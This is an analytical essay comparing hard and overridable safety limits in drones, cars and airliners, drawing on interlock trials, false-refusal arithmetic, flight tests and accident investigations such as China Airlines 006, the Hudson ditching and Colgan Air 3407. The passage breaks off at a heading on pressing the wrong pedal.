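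Critics also cited a DJI drone's collision with an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* dates the collision to 9 January, four days before DJI removed the blocks. The collision therefore shows that the old system could fail, but does not show that removing the blocks caused harm. DJI says it found no sign of greater risk in Europe after the change there, but its post gives no figures.

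The move away from blocks has continued. DJI (2025) began converting its remaining no-fly zones worldwide in November 2025 and planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026. The new European technical standard, CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), covers alerts to the pilot and treats geofencing as optional.

Regulators now rely more on identifying who is flying. Under Remote ID, a drone broadcasts its identity, much as a car displays a number plate. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) describes an FAA proposal to restrict airspace over sites such as power stations and prisons. The sites would have to be able to receive these broadcasts. Many commercial operators could still cross the ordinary zones if they notified the site and spent as little time there as practical. Others who entered could face penalties.

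Identification allows for legitimate exceptions, but it deters only people who expect to be identified. In the United States, recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt from Remote ID. In October 2026, DJI warned of a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and also turns off the identification signal (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*).

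### Room for emergencies

Even a system that applies the legal limit correctly can stop someone who has a good reason to break it. A driver may need to get an injured passenger to hospital, and a rescue team may need to search for a missing child beside an airport. Courts can hear the reason afterwards and excuse such cases, but a hard limit blocks the action whatever the reason.

Overtaking is a more ordinary example. Suppose a driver has to gain 50 metres to pass a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. At 90 km/h this takes 18 seconds, during which the car covers 450 metres in the oncoming lane. At 110 km/h it takes six seconds and about 180 metres. A driver who knows about the limiter can decide not to overtake, usually the right choice. But if the limiter reads a lower speed limit halfway through, it can leave the car exposed to oncoming traffic.

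The systems handle emergencies in different ways. European drivers can override the limiter by pressing harder on the accelerator. In Virginia, the device allows a few seconds at a higher speed for overtaking, a motoring association's spokesperson told WTVR. That would not help on a drive to hospital. Washington's law would let drivers override the limiter three times a month, according to Route Fifty's *Washington to rein in fast drivers with speed limiters* (2025). DJI's old process relied on permission in advance, which is the wrong way to handle an emergency because the emergency may end before anyone has reviewed the request.

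It is better to let the operator release the limit at once and explain afterwards. Some people will abuse this, but a record of each release makes abuse visible, and a cap such as Washington's keeps it from becoming routine. The cap is crude, since a real emergency could come after a driver has wasted all three releases. That risk seems tolerable for drivers with a serious record, but it would be harder to defend for everyone else, who have done nothing to lose the court's trust.

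### Interlocks for drunk drivers

An emergency release is much less useful for a limit based on the driver's condition. Alcohol impairs the judgement needed to decide whether the trip is worth the risk, and many drunk drivers would probably use the release. The main safeguard therefore has to be an accurate test.

Alcohol interlocks are the best-studied example. In a Maryland trial, Kenneth Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 1,387 drivers with several alcohol offences either to a licence that required an interlock or to the usual treatment. Over the first year, the interlock programme reduced the risk of another alcohol-related traffic violation by about 65 per cent. A later review of 15 studies, led by Randy Elder, found a median reduction of 67 per cent in re-arrests while the device was installed. After the device was removed, the re-arrest rate returned to about that of comparable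 offenders.

Random assignment makes the Maryland result particularly useful, because drivers who volunteer for an interlock may already be more determined to stay sober. Both findings concern violations or arrests, which are only a rough guide to crashes. Still, drivers' return to old habits suggests that the interlock works mainly by blocking drunk trips while it is installed. This supports keeping it installed for longer, and gives some reason to doubt that a few months with a speed limiter will change a driver's habits permanently.

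In Europe, Regulation 2019/2144 requires new vehicles to have a standard interface for fitting an alcohol interlock, but not the interlock itself. It also requires a system that detects signs of drowsiness and warns the driver. The system only warns, which is appropriate because its evidence is weaker than an interlock's. A breath test measures alcohol directly, while a drowsiness system infers the driver's state from signs such as wandering steering, which a side wind or a poor road can also cause.

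### The American mandate and the "kill switch"

Section 24220 of the US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 orders NHTSA to require new passenger vehicles to have technology that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects impairment. The technology may measure blood alcohol, monitor how the person drives, or do both. It would apply to every driver and must work passively, so no one would have to blow into a tube.

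The strongest argument for the mandate is that interlocks reach only people the police have already caught. Most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no recent conviction for drunk driving. NHTSA counted about 12,400 deaths in U.S. crashes involving a drunk driver in 2023, so a reliable device in every car could save many lives.

The act gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue the rule. The agency asked for information in January 2024 and then missed the deadline. Manufacturers will have at least two years to comply after a final rule, so no car on sale in October 2026 has to carry the technology.

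Opponents call it a "kill switch". Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, has led attempts in the House of Representatives to cut off its funding. The House rejected his amendment by 229 votes to 201 in November 2023, and rejected another in January 2026.

The phrase combines two objections. One is that the police or the government could turn off someone's car from a distance. Section 24220 does not require a remote connection or give anyone outside the car control of it. But it also contains no rules on who may see the data, so concern about access to it is reasonable. A legislature could address this concern as the European regulation does, by prohibiting drowsiness systems from making their data available to third parties and requiring them to delete it immediately after processing.

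The other objection, which privacy rules would not address, is that the system could wrongly stop a car from moving. A sober driver might be stranded on a cold night or while trying to escape a violent partner. A system that monitors driving may detect impairment only once the car is on a motorway, where stopping in a traffic lane could be more dangerous than continuing slowly to an exit. The act leaves NHTSA to decide what "prevent or limit" should mean in such cases.

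### How often the machine would be wrong

Even a very accurate sensor can produce many false refusals when few drivers are impaired. Suppose, for illustration, that one trip in 1,000 involves an impaired driver, and that the sensor stops all of these trips but also 0.1 per cent of sober ones. In a million trips, it would stop all 1,000 impaired drivers and 999 of the 999,000 sober ones. About half of all refusals would therefore affect sober drivers, although the sensor is right on 99.9 per cent of trips.

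In general, if a share *p* of trips is impaired, the sensor catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sober ones, then the share of refusals that are false is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

The table keeps the assumption that the sensor catches every impaired driver.

| Impaired trips | Sober trips wrongly flagged | Share of refusals that hit sober drivers |
|---|---|---|
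| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.1% | 2% |

The last row might represent a group of repeat offenders. The sensor is no better than in the second row, but a much smaller share of its refusals are mistakes, because more of the people it tests are drunk. This is a strong argument for starting with convicted drivers. It also means that good results with interlocks in that group do not show that the same device would suit all drivers.

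If half of all refusals are false, the system delays one sober driver for each drunk trip it prevents. Society might accept that if the sober driver only has to wait five minutes and try again. But a driver who makes three trips a day would face a false refusal about once a year. Across 200 million such drivers, that would be about 600,000 false refusals a day, a few of them during emergencies.

A second test helps if the errors are random and independent. If each test wrongly fails a sober driver 0.1 per cent of the time, both would do so on only one in a million sober trips. But if the cause persists, as when a camera misreads a driver's facial paralysis as intoxication, the second test will probably give the same wrong result. The same person may then be refused repeatedly even though the average error rate is very low. Regulators would need to check the error rate separately for people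 with such conditions, and give wrongly refused drivers another way to prove they are sober.

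## Limits that cannot be exceeded and limits a pilot can push through

If an alcohol sensor wrongly stops a sober driver from starting a car, the driver can wait and try again, but a pilot whose command is wrongly blocked in flight may have only seconds to respond. The two largest makers of airliners disagree about how firm such limits should be. The computers in Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft prevent the pilot from exceeding the flight envelope. The computers in Boeing's 777 warn the pilot and resist the command, but a determined pilot can still exceed the envelope.

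### The Airbus limits

*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) lists the limits that the flight computers enforce on the Airbus A330. Ron Rogers, an airline captain, chaired the committee that produced the report at the Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union. However hard the pilot pushes or pulls, the computers hold the load between -1 g and +2.5 g with the flaps up, and between 0 and 2 g with the flaps out. They stop the nose at 30 degrees above the horizon and 15 degrees below it, and they stop the bank at 67 degrees. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the speed settles at 16 knots above the normal maximum. The computers also keep the wing from stalling.

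The bank limit is consistent with the load limit, because a level turn at 67 degrees of bank requires about 2.6 g. An aircraft that banked more steeply could not hold its altitude without exceeding the load limit.

NTSB (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on an A320 that came down in the Hudson River, describes the aircraft's stall protection. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, the position of the stick sets that angle directly. Pulling the stick fully back gives the largest angle the computers permit, and letting go of the stick returns the angle to the threshold.

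Airbus says that the protections keep working after any single failure, but that some or all of them can stop working after several failures at once. According to Rogers, A330 pilots have no approved way to switch the protections off.

The system makes it easy to use nearly all of the aircraft's performance. When a ground-proximity warning sounds, an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back and selects full thrust. The computers then bring the aircraft to the best angle of attack or the highest permitted load, and the speed brakes retract automatically. In an older airliner, the pilot has to raise the nose at about 3 degrees per second to between 15 and 20 degrees, then hold it where the stick shaker just begins to rattle. This is difficult because the force needed on the control column changes with speed and thrust. Most airliners also have no load gauge, and Rogers notes that fear of breaking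 the aircraft can delay a recovery.

In 1995, an American Airlines crew flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, while trying to climb away from it. Investigators calculated that if the crew had held the stick-shaker angle perfectly, the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact. Rogers, who argues for more pilot authority, thinks fly-by-wire might have prevented the crash.

### The Boeing limits

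On the 777, the control column grows heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, and the pilot gets visual and spoken warnings. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall or overstress the aircraft. A marker on the display shows the nose angle at which the stick shaker will start, but the growing force on the column is the only warning that the load has passed 2.5 g.

Pilots can also remove the protections altogether with a switch on the panel above their heads. The switch, which has a guard to prevent accidental use, shuts off the main flight computers and connects the controls directly to the surfaces.

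The choice between hard and soft limits may have depended partly on the controls. Rogers cites unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight research company, which suggests that growing resistance works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance. The Airbus sidestick moves only a short distance, so Airbus may have had little alternative to hard limits once it had chosen it.

### The 1999 flight tests

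The pilots' association compared the two designs in flight. Its committee practised in each manufacturer's simulator, then flew an A330-200 from Airbus's test centre in Toulouse and a 777-300 from Boeing's in Seattle. Four pilots took part in the Boeing flight: Rogers, who flew the A320 for United Airlines, a Delta first officer who had been an Air Force test pilot, a Northwest first officer who had taught at the Air Force's test pilot school, and a Northwest 747 captain. All but the Delta pilot also took part in the Airbus flight. None of them was qualified on either model, but the three on the Airbus flight were qualified on the A320, which has controls similar to the A330's.

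The manoeuvre imitated an escape from rising ground. The pilot descended at 1,500 feet per minute, then pulled up at a set height and applied full thrust. In some runs the pilot aimed to raise the nose at the standard 3 degrees per second. In others the pilot pulled the Airbus stick fully back, or raised the Boeing's nose much more aggressively. The table shows the runs Rogers used for the comparison.

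| Aircraft and configuration | Nose rate | Load | Height lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | 5.5°/s (full back stick) | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
| A330, landing, 145 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 82 ft | 7.8 s |
| A330, landing, 145 knots | 6.0°/s (full back stick) | 1.44 g | 52 ft | 5.3 s |
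| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s |
| 777, landing, 150 knots | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| 777, landing, 150 knots | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 67 ft | 4.8 s |

Rogers gives two sets of figures for the height the A330 lost in its landing configuration. His table of results gives 52 and 82 feet, the figures shown here, but his text gives 35 and 75 feet. In both sets, the aircraft lost less height with full back stick than with the measured pull. With the flaps up, full back stick also left the aircraft 172 feet higher at the point when the measured pull had just regained its starting height.

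The faster pull in the 777 worked with the flaps up but lost more height in the landing configuration, contrary to what the simulator had predicted. This is possibly because the elevator raises the nose by pushing the tail down, which briefly reduces lift. The landing-configuration run also shows how a soft limit can let a pilot raise the nose too far. The nose reached 30 degrees and the stick shaker started. After gaining 900 feet, the aircraft had slowed to 105 knots and stopped climbing, even at full thrust.

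Rogers concluded that soft limits had no distinct advantage when the pilot simply pulled and held the controls. When pilots had to keep adjusting the controls to reach a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330. The team still preferred the 777's soft limits. Rogers called this "a subjective judgement", based on the idea that a pilot might need the aircraft's full capability in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

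The table covers very few runs, with a single pull-up on each line, and the test cards list the manoeuvres in both aircraft under Rogers's name. The two versions of the A330's best landing result differ by 17 feet, as do the 777's two landing runs. The aircraft also flew at different speeds and weights, and the pilot knew when to pull up and so was not startled. The results are more believable because they go against the preference of the people who reported them, but they are too limited to rank the two designs.

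The tests do show that airlines can fail to take advantage of a hard limit. Beforehand, no US airline with fly-by-wire Airbuses taught the full-back-stick escape that Airbus recommended, because none thought it prudent. They taught the measured pull instead, which keeps pilots from pulling too hard in an older aircraft but leaves an Airbus lower than full back stick would. United changed its procedure because of the tests.

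None of the runs reached 2.5 g, so they did not test the load limit. Runs in the landing configuration could not have reached it, because lift grows with the square of speed. An aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stall speed, a typical approach speed, can reach only about 1.7 g before it stalls. At low speed the stall protection restrains the pilot before the load limit does, and going past the stall would reduce lift. A pilot has much more to gain from exceeding the load limit at high speed.

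### The room above 2.5 g

The argument for letting pilots exceed a limit starts from the fact that designers make mistakes. According to Rogers, the designers of the original F-16's hard limits did not predict a kind of deep stall that pilots later encountered. The computers did not let the pilot move the controls far enough to escape, so the pilot could only eject. The makers later added a manual override. Airbus assumed that no A300 would roll faster than 40 degrees per second, and made a display computer reset itself above that rate. One exceeded that rate during an upset, and the pilots temporarily lost all their displays. Rogers also cites an A320 that overran a wet runway in Warsaw after its computers failed to detect that it had landed.

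Rogers adds an argument about the load limit, based on structural strength. The limit applies to the load factor, which is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. Designers usually set it at 2.5 g for the maximum take-off weight, and regulations require the aircraft to withstand 50 per cent more, or about 3.8 g, without breaking. A pilot held to 2.5 g therefore cannot use the loads between those two figures, which might damage the aircraft but should not destroy it.

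Late in a flight, the margin may be larger still, because the aircraft has burned much of its fuel. An A320 weighing 169,750 pounds at take-off needs 424,375 pounds of lift to pull 2.5 g. Adding 50 per cent gives 636,562 pounds. If the aircraft weighs 130,000 pounds during its descent, the same lift corresponds to

636,562 / 130,000 ≈ 4.9 g.

Rogers concedes that engineering analysis did not support this figure, and that the aircraft is only required to withstand 3.8 g, whatever its weight. The calculation treats the aircraft as a wing lifting a single load. But an engine weighs the same however much fuel is left, so at 4.9 g its mountings carry almost twice the load they carry at 2.5 g. The weight of fuel in the wings also offsets some of the lift on them, and this effect disappears as the engines burn the fuel.

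How much height would the extra load save? If an aircraft dives at an angle *γ* and a constant speed *V*, and the pilot pulls up with a steady load factor *n*, it loses

(*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

before it is level. The next table applies this to a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second and to the gentle descent used in the flight tests. It leaves out the height lost while the load builds up.

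| Load held | Lost from a 30-degree dive | Lost from a descent of 1,500 ft/min |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g | 1,140 ft | 6 ft |
| 3.0 g | 870 ft | 5 ft |
| 3.5 g | 700 ft | 4 ft |
| 4.9 g | 450 ft | 2 ft |

An extra half a g saves about 270 feet in the steep dive, which could easily decide whether the aircraft hits the ground, but only about a foot in the gentle descent. In the flight tests, most of the height loss happened before the load had built up, so pulling promptly mattered far more than pulling past 2.5 g. An airliner descending normally towards a hill its crew have not seen is much closer to the gentle descent, at least at the start of the escape. The load limit matters mainly after an upset, when the aircraft is already diving.

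### China Airlines 006

Rogers's main example of such an upset is China Airlines Flight 006. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985 when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot, which could not use the rudder, turned the control wheel left as far as it could. The aircraft kept slowing and began to roll right. The captain, who had not applied rudder either, disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft then rolled onto its back in cloud and dived, with its nose as much as 69 degrees below the horizon.

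The flight recorder registered 4.8 g at 30,552 feet and 5.1 g at 19,083 feet. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. Of the 274 people on board, two were seriously injured.

An Airbus of the kind Rogers tested would not have let the pilots pull more than 2.5 g, but the recorder data make it doubtful that this limit would have killed everyone. After the first peak, the aircraft fell another 20,000 feet. The crew had probably lost their sense of which way was up, and they thought their attitude instruments had failed. The captain pulled back until the airspeed dropped to about 100 knots or less, far below the stall speed of about 155.

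He recovered only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. By his account it was then flying at about 180 knots. At that speed the wings could lift at most (180/155)² times the weight, or about 1.35 g. Even at the 221 knots recorded near the bottom, the limit was only about 2 g. So an Airbus's limits would have allowed the final recovery. The harder pulls higher up did slow the descent, and without them the aircraft might have come out of the cloud faster or more steeply. But the aircraft had at least 19,000 feet of air below it during both pulls, which left some room for a gentler one.

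The damage is also a rough test of the arithmetic about lighter aircraft, since the 747 had become lighter by burning fuel for ten hours. The wings had strength to spare at 5 g. They bent upwards permanently by two or three inches, which was within the manufacturer's tolerances. But large pieces of the tailplane broke off, and the fittings that hold up the landing gear tore loose.

*Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) reports a different reply from Airbus. John Lauber, then head of its safety office in Washington, believed the dive would never have begun in one of its aircraft, because the computers would have given up height to keep it flying as the speed fell. This argument is persuasive for an upset that starts with a slow loss of speed, and the bank limit should also have stopped the roll. It is less persuasive when violent turbulence throws an aircraft outside the envelope. Rogers pointed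 out that Airbus's software includes a mode for abnormal attitudes, so its own designers expected this to happen occasionally.

### The flare on the Hudson

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia Airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain ditched the A320 in the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. Pilots still argue about whether the plane's automated protections helped him.

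Just before touchdown, a pilot flares, or raises the nose to slow the descent. According to the NTSB, the aircraft was flying so slowly that its stall protection was active for the last 150 feet. The captain pulled the stick fully back in the last 50 feet, but the computers weakened his command. The aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees, although he had commanded the system's maximum of 17.5.

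Airbus's stall protection caps the angle of attack, but under some conditions other features of the software reduce the pilot's nose-up commands before the aircraft reaches that cap. Airbus's training did not cover this, and investigators recommended that it should. So even with a hard limit, the software can intervene earlier than a pilot who knows only the maximum angle would expect.

The investigators nevertheless concluded that the aircraft had performed as well as it could at that weight and configuration, and that the captain could pull fully back without risking a stall. With a soft limit, he would have had to judge for himself how far he could pull back before stalling, without engine power and over water that gave him few clues to his height. If he had misjudged this at 50 feet, the aircraft could have dropped. He was already too busy to watch his speed closely, and the repeated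 ground-proximity alerts had probably silenced the low-speed warning.

Flying faster earlier in the descent would have allowed a better flare under either kind of limit, but that was hard to do. In simulator trials, pilots who knew what was coming met the manufacturer's touchdown targets only once in 12 attempts. The software may have made the landing somewhat harder while protecting the captain from a much worse outcome. The investigation did not establish how much the missing 3.5 degrees would have softened the impact.

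### American Airlines 587

A pilot who is free to exceed the design loads can also do so by mistake. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, flew into the wake of a Boeing 747 shortly after taking off from New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard, first one way and then the other. The tail fin broke off and the aircraft crashed into a residential area. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

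NTSB (2004) attributed the crash of Flight 587 to the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" use of the rudder, which loaded the fin beyond its ultimate design strength. The design of the rudder system and the airline's training contributed. According to FlightGlobal's *NTSB says design must be modified and that airline's training also contributed*, the training encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help level the wings after an upset and exaggerated the effect a wake could have on a large aircraft. The wake never brought Flight 587 close to an upset.

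This case is a problem for the view that pilots should decide whether to exceed the limits in an emergency. The first officer apparently believed he was in an emergency and responded much as his training had suggested, but his response was the only serious danger to the aircraft. AIN's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007) reports the investigators' view that pilots never need alternating full rudder to control an airliner. A limit on such reversals would therefore have taken away little control that pilots needed.

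The protections on later Airbuses might not have saved the flight. Airbus lists protections for angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank, vertical load and energy, but not for the sideways load on the fin. On the A320 they act in pitch and roll, while the rudder has conventional controls. Capping how far the rudder moves would not be enough either, because a deflection that is safe when the aircraft is flying straight can overload the fin when the aircraft is already swinging sideways from the previous deflection. To prevent this, an automated system would have to limit the sequence of commands as well as the size of each.

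### Fewer losses of control

Single accidents cannot settle the question because each side can cite ones that support its view. More broadly, Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. If this refers to the rate per flight, these aircraft have about one-ninth the rate of the aircraft they are compared with. Airbus gives no rates or method with the figure, and much else changed between the generations, so envelope protection may not explain the whole fall.

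Newer aircraft have more reliable engines and clearer displays, and their pilots have better simulators and better warnings of terrain and weather. Airlines that can afford new aircraft may also spend more on training and maintenance. All of this should reduce accidents with or without envelope protection. It would help to know how much other kinds of accident fell over the same generations, particularly those the protections cannot affect, such as collisions on the ground. If those had fallen by 70 per cent, for example, the protections would account for much less of the improvement.

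The best evidence on stability control in cars came from comparing the same models with and without the system. Nobody can repeat that comparison for airliners, because the A320 has had its protections from the start. Comparing 777s with A330s from the same years would come closer, but large airliners lose control so rarely that one or two accidents could reverse the result.

The decline gives moderate support to the idea that some protection is better than none. Rogers never disputed that idea, and his pilots found the protections in both aircraft highly desirable. The decline does not favour hard limits over soft ones, because Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787, whose limits are soft, among the aircraft with envelope protection.

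### A hard limit with a release

Rogers recommended combining the two designs. The pilot could pull the stick fully back and rely on the computers to keep the aircraft within the limit, as in an Airbus. A pilot who needed to exceed the limit could then release it. Unlike with a soft limit, a frightened pilot could not exceed it simply by pulling harder.

Other aircraft already had releases of this kind. On the Embraer EMB-145, a regional jet, one button on the control column disables the stick pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90 had one for engine thrust. Its engines were rated at 25,000 or 28,000 pounds, depending on the airline's order, but could produce more than 30,000. A pilot could get the extra thrust by pushing the throttles through a mechanical gate, while the computers still protected the engines from overspeeding.

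Simulator trials at United Airlines suggest that extra thrust can help an aircraft recover from windshear, a sudden change of wind that can make it lose speed and height. In one set of trials, a 777 flew into windshear soon after take-off. It lost 380 feet on average with engines of 74,000 pounds of thrust, and 200 feet with engines of 90,000 pounds. The autopilot flew every recovery, so differences in piloting did not affect the result. The case for letting pilots push through a limit is particularly good for thrust, because airlines often restrict it to save fuel and make engines last longer. Too much thrust can make some aircraft hard to control, but where that is not a problem, avoiding a crash matters far more than engine wear.

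Evans reports that Rogers wanted a sidestick button that would raise the load limit from 2.5 to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with a second. Lauber objected that the extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one. That would be a good reason not to release every limit together, but a button could raise the load limit and leave the stall protection on. The computers would give the pilot the extra load only when the aircraft was flying fast enough to produce it.

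Lauber also objected that pilots would need training in when to press the button, and that there were no data on which to base it. This objection is harder to answer. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career, and few experience anything near 2.5 g in training. Such a pilot would have to recognise within seconds that 2.5 g would not be enough. The crew of China Airlines 006 could not have judged this, because they could not tell which way up they were.

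The position of a release matters for the same reason. The 777's overhead switch is hard to press by accident, but a pilot pulling up to avoid a mountain has little time to reach for it. It is better suited to cases where the computer malfunctions and the pilot wants to turn off the protections altogether. A button under the thumb is quick enough to reach when pulling up from a mountain, but a startled pilot might press it by accident. Requiring two presses, or a press held during the pull, would reduce that risk but take slightly longer.

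Rogers also suggested a load limit that the computers would adjust continuously for weight, speed and balance. A light aircraft could then pull more g than a heavy one without the pilot having to decide anything. But engineers would first have to do the structural analysis missing from the 4.9 g calculation and show that the tail, engine mountings and landing gear, as well as the wings, could stand the load.

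## Human error and human rescue under stress

Advocates of hard limits often describe a frightened operator who pulls too hard or presses the wrong pedal, and an automatic limit that prevents the harm. This reasoning holds only if stress leads pilots and drivers to give bad commands and the machine can detect those commands from the state of the vehicle.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is the brief involuntary reaction to a sudden strong stimulus, such as a bang or a violent lurch. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) explain in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* that the absence of an expected event can surprise a pilot but cannot startle one. A quietly developing fault may also surprise a crew without startling them, and someone who expects a loud noise may still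 flinch at it.

Startle affects movement first. The muscles of the face react about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus, the neck tenses, and the person may freeze. According to Diarra and colleagues, startle impairs simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10. Attention turns to the source of the shock, and the person processes information less well for 30 to 60 seconds. In the first 3 seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres.

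Surprise mainly affects memory and understanding. In *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, Landman (2019) calls a pilot's knowledge of a familiar kind of situation a "frame". The pilot uses it to judge what to expect, where to look and what to do. When something doesn't fit, the pilot has to adapt the frame or switch to another, which takes mental effort and is harder under stress. Until the pilot has done this, even a well-known procedure may not come to mind. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that pilots may drop a well-learned procedure and do the first thing they think of.

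A pilot who misunderstands what the aircraft is doing can give a wrong command even without a shock. In one of Landman's experiments, the researchers misled participants about the aircraft's bank, and the participants then misread the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows pitch and bank. When asked to level the wings, some moved the controls the wrong way. They did so too quickly for startle to be a likely explanation, and some took a long time to correct the mistake.

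### Emergencies in the simulator

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on emergencies including stalls, windshear and engine failures. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies occurred as they had in training, but that the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies occurred in unfamiliar ways.

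The experimenters did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, so the unfamiliar versions may simply have been harder. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, kept the emergency the same and changed only what the pilots expected. Twenty airline pilots practised stall recovery, then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. About half faced the unannounced stall first. Each time, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose up.

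Before the unannounced stall, the researchers told the pilots that they had moved on to a study of motion illusions. Just as the stall began, the researchers asked the pilots to look down and rate how sick they felt.

When warned in advance, 16 of the 20 pilots began by pushing the nose down without large simultaneous roll or rudder inputs, but only six did so when surprised. The number who pushed enough to avoid late or repeated stall warnings fell from ten to five. The average time before the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although looking away probably accounts for some of the delay. On the study's four criteria, 14 pilots did worse when surprised and none did better.

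Yet all 20 pilots recovered, and none came close to a critical safety limit. They lost an average of 1,693 feet in the unannounced stall and 1,508 in the announced one. They did not seem much more frightened when surprised. Their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both stalls, and their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly. The experiment is good evidence that expectation affects how well pilots follow a procedure, but it does not show how they would cope with real danger.

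Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights in a simulated twin-engine light aircraft. While flying, they listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Slow or wrong answers suggested that the pilot had little attention to spare. After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5. The table gives averages for five of the flights, with answers to the number task shown as changes from each pilot's test on the runway.

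| Event | Startle | Surprise | Added time per answer | Drop in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s | 2 points |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s | 5 points |
| Main display goes blank | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s | 2 points |
| False stall alarm | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s | 10 points |
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s | 30 points |

After allowing for differences between pilots and between events, Chen and colleagues found that each extra point of startle on a scale from 1 to 5 was associated with answers 49 milliseconds slower, or only about 0.2 seconds across the whole scale. Surprise had no significant separate effect on speed, and neither reaction significantly affected accuracy. The lightning strike was the most startling event but slowed pilots no more than an ordinary take-off, and its effect soon passed. The engine failure, which forced them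 to keep correcting the aircraft's roll and yaw, slowed them much more.

This suggests that the work an emergency creates can take up more attention than the fright does. It doesn't contradict the stall experiment, because answering questions about numbers is different from choosing a recovery. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their events were not puzzling enough to make pilots rethink the situation.

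Training can reduce some of these problems. Landman found that ten pilots who had practised in varied, unpredictable scenarios handled a new situation better than ten who had known what was coming when they practised. In another experiment, a checklist for surprising events improved pilots' later planning, but they tended to start the checklist too early, and their immediate responses got worse. An automatic limit is therefore most useful in the first few seconds, when pilots have the least time to use what they have learned.

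### Colgan Air 3407

In February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, at night in icing conditions. The crew of the Bombardier turboprop let its speed fall to about 130 knots, when the stick shaker started to warn of a stall. The wing still had some margin before stalling because the crew had selected an icing setting that triggered the warning at a higher speed.

According to the NTSB's accident report, the captain pulled back on the control column, which raised the load to about 1.4 g. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load, so the pull alone raised the stall speed by about 18 per cent while the aircraft was slowing down. The wing stalled, and the stick pusher moved the column forward, but the captain pulled against it. The pusher activated three times, and his pull grew from about 40 pounds of force the first time to about 160 the third. Meanwhile,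 the first officer raised the flaps, which made the stall harder to escape. All 49 people on board died, as did one person on the ground.

After the stick shaker activated, the control column never moved forward of neutral (FAA, 2022). The NTSB identified the captain's response to the shaker as the probable cause. The stick pusher detected the danger and gave the right command, but the captain was able to overpower it. With working sensors, a hard limit on the angle of attack would probably have prevented the same pull from stalling the wing.

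It is less clear that stress explains why the captain pulled back. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* points out that pulling back fitted the goal he had learned in training, which was to maintain level flight. Airlines often taught pilots to lose as little height as possible when recovering from an approaching stall, and did not have to let them experience a stick pusher in the simulator. The captain may have been startled, but he may also have been doing something close to what he had practised. After the accident, the NTSB recommended training with full, unexpected stalls, and the FAA changed its training rules in 2013.

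*Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, proposes a NASA cockpit with soft limits, so that pilots can still use the aircraft's full capability. But the accident raises a problem for designers who treat force as a sign of intention, because a confused pilot may pull just as hard as one who understands the situation.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

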